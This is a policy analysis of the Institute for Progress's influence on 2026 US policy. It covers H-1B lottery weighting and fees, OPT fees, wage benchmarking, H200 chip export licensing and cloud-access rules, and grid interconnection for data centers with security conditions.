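The lottery weights are based on four wage levels that the Labor Department sets for each occupation and area, from entry level to fully competent. The levels exist to enforce the requirement that employers pay H-1B workers at least the "prevailing wage" for the job. Under the new rule, a worker at Level I gets one entry in the lottery and a worker at Level IV gets four.

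The levels compare workers' pay only with that of others in the same occupation and place. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), another Washington think tank, gave the example of an exercise physiologist in Jacksonville, Florida, who earns $55,000. That is high for the occupation there, so the physiologist is at Level IV and gets four entries. A software developer in San Francisco who earns $155,000 is at Level I and gets one entry, because developers there are well paid. If each entry had a 15% chance of winning, the physiologist's chance would be 48% and the developer's 15%, although the developer earns almost three times as much.

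Real petitions show the same pattern. The Institute for Progress's *The “Wage Level” Mirage* (2025) lists a landscape architect paid $36,090 at Level IV and an OpenAI researcher with a PhD paid $280,000 at Level II. These are extreme cases, but the Economic Innovation Group found that wage level explains only a quarter of the variation in H-1B salaries. DHS had argued that salary is a reasonable proxy for skill and that higher salaries go with higher levels. The claim about skill is a better argument for ranking by salary than by level.

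Neufeld estimated the overall effect using records of every H-1B registration from fiscal 2021 to 2024, which Bloomberg had obtained by suing DHS. He linked the lottery winners' petitions to Labor Department files that give each worker's wage level. Because the winners were a random sample of all applicants, he could reconstruct the whole pool and rerun the selection 1,000 times for each year under different rules.

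| Outcome | Random lottery | Weighted by wage level | Ranked by pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas for large outsourcers | Baseline | 8% more | Over 60% fewer |
| Visas for foreign students in the US | Baseline | 7% fewer | 7% more |
| Visas for people with PhDs | Baseline | 22% more | 148% more |
| Median salary | $92,000 | $95,000 | $140,000 |

Outsourcers gain from the weighting because they tend to register mid-career staff at Levels II and III, while other employers hire more beginners at Level I. If applicants had been ranked by pay, no one earning less than $130,000 would have won a visa in fiscal 2024. The San Francisco developer would have received one, but the physiologist would not.

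The simulation assumes that employers would keep registering the same kinds of workers, but a company could call a software developer a "computer programmer" and reach a higher wage level at the same salary. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Impact of Higher Prevailing Wages on the H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026) estimated that such relabeling could cancel 19% of the pay increase from combining the weighted lottery with higher wage floors.

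Ranking visa applicants by pay can favor finance over computing, which is a drawback for a think tank concerned with AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026) estimates that three alternatives to the DHS rule would move many more visas from computing to finance, management and consulting than the rule itself. Pay measures what an employer will spend on a worker, which can differ from what the worker adds to American technology. IFP used a pure pay ranking only as a simple comparison, but adjusting pay for age and region would not remove the bias toward finance.

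### The $103,265 fee

In August 2026 DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition under the cap, including those for foreign students already in the country. A typical employer's total fees per petition would rise from $3,595 to $106,860. An immigration lawyer told the American Institute of Physics that an employer would get no refund if USCIS denied the petition, and that the worker could later leave for another company.

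DHS based the fee on a law that lets it recover the cost of deciding immigration cases. It multiplied the fee by 85,000 petitions to get $8.8 billion a year, which would pay for much of the legal immigration system. The Institute for Progress objects that 64% of the money would go to agencies other than USCIS, including almost $3 billion for the immigration courts that handle deportation cases. It argues that the law covers only "adjudication and naturalization services" and that agencies can't add to their budgets without Congress's permission. DHS replies that the law lets it reimburse "any appropriation" spent on such services. DHS relied on a similar theory in 2019, but a court halted that rule for an unrelated reason, so the question remains open.

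The fee's effect depends on how many employers would pay it. To estimate serious demand, IFP multiplied the fiscal 2026 registrations by 71%, the share of selections that led to a visa, and got about 243,000. Demand could therefore fall by 65% before any of the 85,000 visas went unused. IFP then compared five estimates of how demand would respond to a $100,000 charge.

| Evidence | Fall in demand | Fall in visas used |
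|---|---|---|
| Economist George Borjas's model, with H-1B workers paid 16% less than similar Americans | 63% | None |
| Same model, with a 5% gap found by Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek | About 70% | 13% |
| Same model, with a 6% pay premium found by Michael Clemens | 78% | 38% |
| IFP's July 2026 survey of regular H-1B sponsors | 77.5% | 36% |
| Response to the 2025 payment | 91% | 75% |

The first three of these five results use the same model, so they aren't independent of each other. Companies answering the survey had a reason to exaggerate. The 91% figure comes from actual behavior, but employers could avoid the 2025 payment by hiring someone already in the United States, and they couldn't avoid the new fee that way. Together, the estimates suggest that some visas would probably go unused, but they don't support a precise forecast.

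DHS's own forecast is worse. Relying on an earlier version of Borjas's paper, DHS assumed that employers would file just as many petitions despite the higher fee. It checked this by comparing the number of petitions each company filed with the total fees that company paid. That comparison can't show how employers respond to a higher fee, because a company that files 100 petitions pays about 100 times as much as one that files a single petition, whatever the fee is. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) also noted that the fee can raise the full amount DHS forecasts only if it deters nobody, but DHS also presents it as a way to protect American jobs.

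IFP is open to using price to choose workers. It suggested an auction in which USCIS would open registration at $103,265, require employers to make a binding promise to pay, and lower the price in rounds until enough employers had signed up to fill the cap. All of them would then pay the final price. Suppose only 50,000 employers would pay the full fee, but 85,000 would pay $60,000. Either price would raise about $5 billion, but the lower one would bring in 35,000 more workers. IFP thinks Congress would have to authorize both the auction and the fee.

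Public comments closed on September 24, and the fee was still only a proposal in early December.

### The fee on work after graduation

Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work in their field for up to 12 months, usually after they graduate. STEM graduates can add another 24 months, which gives them up to three years to enter the H-1B lottery more than once. By IFP's count, 64% of foreign STEM graduates use OPT.

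In October 2026, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. The university would have to pay the fee before recommending the student for OPT. If an employer then sponsored the graduate for an H-1B under the August proposal, the two fees would total more than $203,000.

DHS bases the proposed Optional Practical Training (OPT) fee on its general power to set the conditions on which students enter the country. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that the fee would be a tax, because DHS had not tied the amount to the cost of running the program. The Massachusetts court had rejected the 2025 payment as a tax, but the government had used a different power to impose that payment, so the ruling doesn't settle whether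 the OPT fee is lawful. The fee was still a proposal in early December.

*DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (Institute for Progress, 2026) gives two estimates of how the fee would affect participation. The first applies published research on how supply and demand for OPT respond to price, and finds a fall of 23% to 99%, which is too wide a range to be much use. The second comes from a survey in which current and recent students said they would be 40% to 80% less likely to try to stay. It relies on what students say they would do, but the university would get the bill and might refuse to recommend them at all.

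Averaging across a range of scenarios, IFP calculated that after ten years the high-skill STEM workforce would be 6.3% smaller and the economy would lose about $362 billion a year, or 1.2% of its output. IFP cites a National Academies paper in which the estimated loss from a one-third drop in foreign graduates is $220 billion to $439 billion, so IFP's average is plausible for a drop of about that size. IFP also expected 46,000 fewer Americans to enroll in bachelor's and master's programs each year, because foreign students' tuition helps pay for Americans' places.

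DHS says the fee would combat fraud. It found more than 10,000 participants, about 3% of the total, working for "highly suspect employers", some of which listed homes as the workplace of hundreds of students. IFP proposes barring such employers instead. That is a better remedy for fraud, but it would not achieve DHS's other goal of shrinking the program. DHS expects universities facing the fee to recommend only their most promising students.

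### Wages benchmarked to experience

On March 27, 2026, the Labor Department proposed raising the minimum pay at all four wage levels. It expected average pay to rise by about $14,000 a year per worker, according to Mondaq (2026). The department also asked for comments on an alternative called "Experience Benchmarking", the option IFP wanted.

The wage level for a job currently depends on the minimum experience the employer says it requires. A company can say a job needs little experience and then fill it with an experienced foreign worker at a beginner's wage. IFP's alternative would compare the actual worker with Americans of similar experience and education in the same occupation and area.

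In the same example, if American developers in San Francisco with the same degree and two years of experience hypothetically earned a typical $145,000, the foreign developer's $155,000 would be 7% higher, so the hire would not undercut them. If exercise physiologists in Jacksonville with 15 years of experience typically earned $60,000, the foreign physiologist's $55,000 would be 8% too low, and the employer would have to raise the offer or give up the hire. Under the current levels, the physiologist appeared to be the better paid of the two.

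Experience benchmarking corrects the comparison within each occupation, but it doesn't rank one occupation above another. If the physiologist's employer offered $65,000, both workers would pass, and the government would still need a way to choose between them. Experience benchmarking therefore works best alongside selection by pay.

The Institute for Progress' *Experience Matters* (2026), published that July, explains how to put the method into practice. The method would need new data on pay and experience, and IFP had already begun talking to the Census Bureau about that data. The method also fits the law well, because wage levels based on a government survey must be "commensurate with experience, education, and the level of supervision" (Center for Immigration Studies, 2026).

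Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Experience Benchmarking Alternative to the 2026 H-1B Prevailing Wage Rule* (2026) tested the method together with the weighted lottery. Average pay among selected workers was 24.7% higher than under the random lottery, compared with 18.4% higher under the department's main proposal, and more visas went to younger workers. But 56% of registrations fell below the minimum wage, compared with 21% under the main proposal.

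That would still fill the cap, but barely. If 44% of IFP's estimated 243,000 serious registrations remained, there would be about 107,000, and a further 20% drop would leave visas unused. The $103,265 fee would probably cause a bigger drop. Some employers would raise their offers to meet the minimum, keeping more workers in the pool, but the two policies together could still shrink the program.

### The case that H-1B workers undercut Americans

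The administration says employers use H-1B workers to replace Americans at lower pay. The Center for Immigration Studies' *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation* adds that most companies don't have to try to hire an American first, and that recent graduates suffer most. DHS has similarly called OPT "a subsidy for cheap labor", in a statement quoted in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026).

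Economists disagree about whether H-1B workers are underpaid on average, as the estimates from Borjas, He and Ozimek, and Clemens show. But even if Borjas is right, a flat fee is a poor remedy because it would deter fair employers more than the ones who underpay most. IFP assumes that a new H-1B worker earns about $122,000. If that is 16% less than the roughly $145,000 a similar American would earn, the employer saves $23,000 a year and recovers the $103,265 fee in four and a half years. With a 5% gap, recovering the fee takes 16 years, but an H-1B normally lasts six. Experience benchmarking would require the employers who underpay most to raise wages.

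The complaint about recent graduates is harder to answer. A wage floor stops employers from hiring foreign beginners to save money, but it doesn't create more entry-level jobs. IFP's method would also shift visas toward younger workers, who compete most directly with new American graduates. IFP argues more generally that skilled immigrants create work for others, but that is little help to a particular graduate.

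On the labor side, the Economic Policy Institute welcomed the Labor Department's higher wage levels but wanted the lowest one raised to the median for the occupation. A single threshold is simple and leaves little room to argue about a worker's experience, but beginners usually earn less than the median even when their employer pays them fairly. The threshold would shut out the San Francisco developer in the example, who earns more than comparable Americans.

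### What the administration took from IFP

The administration agreed with the Institute for Progress (IFP) in criticizing random selection but didn't adopt its remedy. In its comment on the weighted lottery, IFP said it shared the goal of a more selective program and would prefer to end the lottery. DHS kept the lottery and the wage levels. Trump had promised to reform the H-1B in 2016, and his first administration issued H-1B and wage rules shortly before the 2020 election, according to the Economic Policy Institute (2025). Both happened before IFP existed, so the agreement on selectivity isn't evidence of its influence.

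Experience benchmarking is the one proposal here with good evidence of IFP's influence. On January 14, 2026, the Institute for Progress (2026) gave a presentation to the White House office that reviews regulations. It asked the office to send back any wage rule based on uniform percentiles and have the Labor Department develop an "experience-benchmarked alternative". Ten weeks later, the department's proposal included an alternative with almost the same name. The similar wording and IFP's direct access to officials suggest influence, though the department may already have been working on the idea. The alternative also remained the department's second choice. In September, IFP still described the wage rule as unfinished.

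Officials moved in the opposite direction from IFP's advice on fees. The 2025 payment, which judges stopped, exempted most foreign students, but the 2026 proposals would charge for them twice.

IFP's better results on data centers than on visas probably reflect what officials already wanted. The administration was eager to build data centers, and IFP could offer legal tools for doing it faster, but much of the administration wanted fewer foreign workers. In May 2025 Joseph Edlow, then the nominee to lead USCIS, told senators that he wanted to end work permits for foreign students once they leave school, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *OPT Needs to End*. Evidence about which graduates to keep could do little to persuade an official who wanted to end those permits for all of them. The July 2025 permitting order, which left out IFP's security conditions, fits the same explanation.

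## Chip licences, supply and cloud access in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China and set no limit on the number. In 2026 his administration had to decide how many chips to license, how to keep American buyers from losing out, and what to do about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. IFP had opposed the sales, but now it also advised officials on how to apply the conditions.

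### The January rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China. The new policy applies to chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's processing speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, while its newer B200 exceeds the limit at about 36,000.

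The exporter must certify that a sale meets several conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The sale must not delay any American order or take factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips over the internet. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before export.

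Sending the chips to an American laboratory also lets the government collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 abroad, so a chip sent to an American laboratory is an import. On January 14, Trump put a 25% tariff on the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) suggests the tariff may be a way around the Constitution's ban on export taxes. If the tariff applied to the reported Chinese price of about $27,000, it would come to about $6,750 per chip.

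The rule is easier on Chinese companies at home than abroad. Exports of a chip to a company in Shanghai get case-by-case review, but exports of the same chip to its subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

### How many chips the rule allows

IFP and CNAS both estimated the cap from Epoch AI's count of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025, about half of them H200s. IFP assumed that 75% of the H200s went to American sites and took half of that number, which gave a cap of roughly 787,500 chips. CNAS assumed 85% and got 850,000. IFP treats one million as the upper limit, to allow for AMD's chip and for errors in the sales data. The cap will probably not rise much, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

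They disagree more about how much this would help China. In March, IFP said a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power China could manufacture for itself in 2026, whereas CNAS says its own export estimate is about twice Chinese output. Most of the difference comes from their forecasts of that output. CNAS averaged two outside forecasts to get the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. IFP's October 2025 forecast was 167,000 B300-equivalents, or about 630,000 H200s, which would make a million imported H200s only 1.6 times China's own production. IFP's March figure therefore implies much lower Chinese output than its October forecast.

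CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once chips are in China, one company can pass them to another. The rule also relies on companies such as Alibaba to report on their customers, although Chinese law requires these companies to assist the military and security services. The laboratory test is more reliable because it happens before the chips leave the country, but it covers only what a chip can do and can't show who will use it. The administration can also change the cap at any time.

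### IFP's test for supply diversion

The January rule makes exporters certify that American customers will lose no supply, but it doesn't specify how BIS should check this. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), published on March 27, proposed a method that treats chips Nvidia already has in stock differently from chips it has yet to make.

Selling a chip already in stock to China diverts supply if even one American customer would have bought it at the Chinese price. The public evidence on whether such demand exists is mixed. Sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. But companies were still eager to rent H200s, and the typical rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, even though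 older chips usually get cheaper.

The price evidence is also inconclusive. The reported price of $27,000 is below the $30,000 to $34,000 that sellers ask online but above the $17,000 to $19,000 that some customers reportedly pay. IFP concluded that the public evidence of diversion from stock was weak, and that BIS would need private information about orders and prices to be sure.

The one-customer standard is very strict, because BIS could nearly always find a buyer for a discounted chip. It also goes further than the rule's certificate, which covers delayed orders but not price. The failed GAIN AI Act would have protected American buyers on price too, and IFP's test would provide some of that protection through licensing.

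For new production, IFP considers that making a chip for China diverts supply if Chinese and American orders need the same manufacturing inputs, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and the scarce input would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

Every leading AI chip needs a processor made on a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. The H200 and B200 use the same kind of memory stack, so Nvidia can immediately move stacks from one to the other. Other chips compete less directly for production resources. TSMC uses different processes to make the processors for the H200 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, but the two processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. A short run of H200s might not affect Rubin production, but sustained orders could keep TSMC from converting equipment to the newer process.

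The wafers, memory and packaging needed for AI chips were all scarce. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced wafers was three times its capacity. The three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026, and one of them, Micron, could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. Packaging was overbooked until at least mid-2026. Nvidia had reportedly canceled its new gaming chips for 2026, for the first time in nearly 30 years.

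The third condition is the hardest to prove because it depends on what a factory would have made instead. IFP's best evidence is a single episode from early March that shows the trade-off directly. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China when it stopped production to wait for Beijing to allow imports, and it reportedly switched the capacity to Rubin chips to meet American demand. IFP also notes that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which makes it likely that any particular batch of freed inputs would serve American users.

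IFP therefore found strong evidence that new H200 production would take capacity from American customers. CNAS had reached the same view in January, writing that the condition seemed "impossible to credibly meet". Who loses depends on how Nvidia gets the capacity. If it uses its own allocation, its American customers wait longer for Blackwells and Rubins. If it books more capacity, the loss could fall on Google or Amazon, which design their own AI chips, or even on iPhone buyers.

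### How much compute each exported chip costs

IFP uses memory to estimate how many B200s could be delayed by making H200s for China. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight, so the memory in one H200 would supply three-quarters of a B200. Making 100,000 H200s could therefore delay about 75,000 B200s.

A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Each H200 sold to China uses memory that could have gone into 0.75 of a B200, so the United States gives up 3,375 trillion operations a second and China gains 1,979 trillion. The US loss is 1.7 times China's gain. By the same method, the loss is nearly twice China's gain if the memory would have gone into AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and 2.6 times if it would have gone into Microsoft's Maia 200. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 would have displaced up to 187,500 B200s.

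IFP presents these losses as maximums because it assumes that suppliers can't make more memory. It also assumes that memory limits production. If processors were the bottleneck instead, the ratio would be lower. An H200 has one processor and a B200 has two, so each exported H200 would displace about half a B200, or 1.1 times the H200's own performance.

The 1.7 ratio also overstates how much diversion matters to the US compute advantage. In IFP's October model, adding a million H200s to China's supply would cut the US-to-China compute ratio from 31 to about 12. Also subtracting 750,000 B200s from the American total would lower it only to 11. As with the B30A, the main strategic harm from the sales is the compute China gains. Diversion matters more as a legal argument, because the January rule makes it a reason to refuse a license.

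### Whether BIS used the test

IFP wrote a list of questions for BIS to ask. Some ask the exporter how many chips it has in stock, how its delivery times have changed over two years, and what it charges Chinese and American customers. Others are for TSMC and the memory suppliers, because Nvidia can't know what they would make for other customers if it canceled an order. If an exporter can't provide the information, IFP suggests that BIS consider counting that against the licence application.

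Under this test, BIS could have approved sales from old stock if no American buyer wanted the chips at the same price, but it would have had to refuse sales of almost all newly produced chips.

The paper came out ten weeks after the rule, so it can't have shaped the supply certificate. The certificate more closely resembles the GAIN AI Act, which also put American orders first. BIS reviews applications in confidence, so officials could have used IFP's questions without any public record, but no citation or published method shows that they did. The license reviews had little practical effect at first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in mid-March that China had given its approval and that production would restart, but a former White House official testified in April that no H200s had yet arrived.

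### Bills on chips and chipmaking tools

IFP also wrote its test for Congress, which was considering the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Brian Mast introduced the bill in December 2025 to let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. IFP groups it with the GAIN AI Act in a bipartisan effort to put American compute first. A supply test in a statute would be harder to undo than the January certificate, because the administration can change its own rule without Congress.

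The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Limits on chip sales preserve an American advantage only while China can't produce enough good chips of its own, and China still depends on foreign equipment to do so. If only American companies stopped selling this equipment, foreign competitors could take the orders, so the bill would press allies to restrict sales too, as IFP's B30A study had recommended. On December 4, 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed the act among legislation to come.

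### Doubling the American lead

On October 19, 2026, IFP published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which argues that the government could double the lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already has. How ambitious that is depends on how one measures the lead. In the Freedom Frequency article *America and China*, the technology analyst Dan Wang puts American AI companies six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors and says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, puts the compute ratio at 9 to 1.

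If the lead means compute, doubling it would require Chinese compute to grow much more slowly than American compute. CNAS says that American compute has historically grown about threefold a year. At that rate, it would be about 3.7 times as large by the end of 2027, a little over 14 months after IFP's report. The ratio would rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1 only if Chinese compute grew by a factor of less than 1.9 over the same period. Building American data centers faster would help, and so would stricter controls on the chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

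### The November rule on cloud access

The rules had been unclear about Chinese companies outside China since May 2025, when the administration said it would not enforce the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, according to Quartz (2026). On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs a license, wherever it is located. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, called the weekend release rare. BIS said the requirement had been in place since 2023, which is consistent with its January rule that kept the presumption of denial for these companies.

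The guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. A Chinese lab could still pay a foreign data center to run its work on chips it couldn't import.

A second rule, in force since November 19, closed much of that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. A leading lab needs far more than that for training, since OpenAI used about 25,000 older chips for GPT-4 several years ago.

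The rule counts linked data centers as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading Chinese customers across several sites in the same network. It also applies if a chip's owner starts serving Chinese customers after the original sale. Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

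A Chinese company could still rent small numbers of chips from many unconnected operators. That would help little with training a large model, but it could work for serving users, which takes far fewer chips at a time. The rule should therefore slow the training of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones.

The new limit also depends on who the customer is, regardless of whose model the chips run. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. The limit wouldn't apply to an American company that downloads an open Chinese model and offers it to its own customers, because that company isn't a Chinese customer.

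### Southeast Asia

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license to equip a data center in Malaysia, unlike an American competitor. Both would need a license to provide Chinese customers with more than the threshold.

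New evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for such licenses. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server, or 1.6 with cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 0.9 million to 1.2 million H100s. That is above the median of an earlier estimate (660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025) but within its range. The calculation is rough because newer chips deliver more performance for the same power.

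Tao Burga's 2025 proposal for IFP would have cut license-free imports in the same region to 200 chips a year per company. The November rule is stricter for local companies because it ends license-free imports altogether. But Burga would have kept the higher limit for chips with location verification, whereas the government exempted American-owned buyers, which gives chipmakers no direct reason to add security features.

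The limit on renting goes beyond Burga's design, which checked where a chip was but not who used it. The rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. IFP wants better protection for weights, but that category regulated lawful exports rather than theft. BIS had also not been enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule for 18 months.

The overlap in countries is weak evidence that IFP influenced the rule, because Malaysia and Singapore were already well-known smuggling routes. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. IFP had written its licensing proposals mainly for BIS, so even a close match between the proposals and the rule would not show how the proposals had reached its drafters.

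### The cost to US companies and allies

Opponents of export controls say the controls reduce American companies' sales. A million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, less than 3% of the $1 trillion or more in newer chips that Huang expects Nvidia to sell through 2027. During a shortage, Nvidia loses even less when a licence is refused, because it can use the capacity to make newer chips for other customers. The objection is stronger for the 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had in stock, worth about $19 billion at the Chinese price, because few American buyers seemed to want them. For the same reason, IFP found little evidence that selling them would divert supply. If chip factories catch up with demand, refusing licences for newly made H200s will also cost Nvidia more.

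The objection about allies has a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses across much of the world. The Trump administration abandoned that rule amid protests from industry and friendly governments. The November rule again makes companies in friendly countries such as Singapore wait for permission, and this time it exempts their American competitors. Supporters can reply that a license requirement is not a ban and that an honest operator should be able to get a license. But the Gulf states waited six months in 2025 for approval of 35,000 chips, which is long enough for a local data center to lose customers to an American one.

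Some of those customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. For now, Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for China, so it has few to offer abroad. CNAS argues that selling American chips to China could make that shift more likely, because more compute at home would let China export AI infrastructure. Such sales could also leave allies with fewer chips, since the January certificate protects only supply for use in the United States. That would work against the government's AI exports program, which promotes sales of American AI technology to allies.

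The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to answer. Morrison Foerster says the November rule contains "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier deals that gave Chinese companies remote access, so operators could be at risk for business they thought was lawful. Some may also have to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could clarify both points without weakening the limit.

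Operators also can't be sure the policy will last, since the administration loosened limits on sales to China in January and restricted rentals in November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, contrasts two approaches to technology controls, making deals with China over them and enforcing them strictly, and says a middle path is more likely than either.

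## Grid connection and permitting law in 2026

Export controls can slow China, but the United States also needs electricity to run the chips it keeps. In 2026 IFP asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power grid, to give faster grid connections to data centers that protect the grid from hackers. Congress passed a large permitting bill that year, and several states considered restricting data centers.

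### How a data center joins the grid

A company that wants to connect a data center applies to the utility or the regional grid operator. Supply and demand must match at every moment, so engineers simulate how the new site would affect the network under stress, such as on the hottest day of the year. Their studies show which transformers, substations and lines the grid would need, and who should pay for them. In some regions developers wait as long as seven years, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*.

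The Institute for Progress' *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026) explains that speculative applications cause part of the delay. Developers learn the cost of connecting only when the study is finished, so they have a reason to apply at several sites and keep the cheapest. Many utilities study projects one at a time, and each withdrawal can force them to redo the studies for every project later in the queue. In February 2026, the utility Dominion had requests for about 70 gigawatts from large users, compared with its record peak demand of 24 gigawatts.

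Power plants had the same problem until 2023, when FERC told grid operators to study them in groups and charge developers for withdrawing. The capacity waiting to connect then fell from about 2,600 gigawatts in 2023 to 2,300 in 2024. IFP credits the new rules for the drop, but developers had rushed to apply under the old rules in late 2023, so part of it may only reflect the end of that rush.

### What FERC and the states control

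FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that states have "exclusive authority" over retail sales and the location of power plants. A data center involves both federal and state authority because it is a retail customer that draws on the interstate grid. Utilities had mostly set their own terms for connecting such customers.

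In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid by the end of April 2026, and proposed 14 principles for them. In comments filed that November, the Institute for Progress (2025) supported federal control, arguing that FERC had standardized connections for large power plants in 2003 and could do the same for large users. The comparison is imperfect because those plants make wholesale power sales, which FERC clearly regulates, while data centers don't sell power wholesale.

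### A fast lane for flexible data centers

IFP endorsed 13 of the 14 principles in its comments, which it summarized for the public in March 2026. The endorsed principles included deposits to discourage speculative applications and a requirement that large users pay for all the grid upgrades assigned to them. IFP was most enthusiastic about faster studies, perhaps completed in as little as 60 days, for "curtailable" users, who agree to draw less power when the grid is under strain.

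Utilities build the grid for a few hours of peak demand a year, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. IFP cites a Duke University estimate that the country could add 76 gigawatts of demand with little new construction if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. Camus Energy modeled six sites served by one utility and found that a 500-megawatt data center with a flexible connection and its own backup capacity could be fully running in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual. The site would need its own power for 40 to 70 hours a year.

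The trade looks very good for a company training models, because shutting down for 70 hours wastes about as much chip time as opening three days late. A site that serves customers can't simply shut down, so it would need batteries or generators. Six sites are too few to show that the same savings are available across the country.

This was a change of emphasis for IFP, which in 2024 had advised companies to generate power on site to avoid the grid connection queue. By 2026 it thought that leaving the grid entirely was a worse option, because a company that does so has to build spare power plants and doesn't help pay for shared lines.

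### The speed-for-security proposal

IFP's main criticism of the Energy Department's principles was that they only suggested a review of security standards. IFP's June 2026 paper, *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, proposes making security a condition of expedited treatment.

The paper is about grid sabotage. Software can make a large data center drop or resume a gigawatt of demand in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminum smelter takes time to change its power use. In July 2024, a transmission line fault caused data centers to switch to backup power, which cut demand by about 1,500 megawatts at once and made the grid's frequency jump. An attacker who controlled a data center's software could cause such swings repeatedly.

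IFP argued that AI was making these attacks easier. In May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. IFP acknowledged that this does not prove the model could break into a well-protected plant.

To use the fast lane, an operator would promise to:

- list the equipment and communication links that could affect the grid, and separate them from its office and AI computers;
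- restrict remote access, require more than a password to log in, and fix software flaws;
- control changes to its backup power and to the software that manages its demand;
- protect its substations physically, and promptly report any cyber incident that could affect its power use.

In return, the operator would get the faster study. An outside assessor would check the protections before the site received power and periodically afterward. FERC would also direct the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, to prepare permanent security rules. IFP expected NERC's binding standards for data centers to take effect no earlier than 2028, so it wanted the conditions to apply in the meantime.

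The grid proposal is narrower than the Special Compute Zones of 2025, which would have protected model weights from foreign spies, because a company could meet all of its conditions and still have its weights stolen. It is also easier to adopt, since most of the required measures are ordinary security practice and should cost little compared with years of delay. The fast lane would be open to flexible data centers anywhere, not only in chosen regions.

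A weakness of both plans is that companies can decline the offer. A saboteur could target a data center that used the ordinary queue or one that was already running. NERC's permanent standards would cover more data centers than the fast lane would.

### FERC's orders of June 2026

On June 18 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them. It chose not to write a national rule because it thought doing so would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Analysts cited in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought the choice would also protect FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the extent of its powers.

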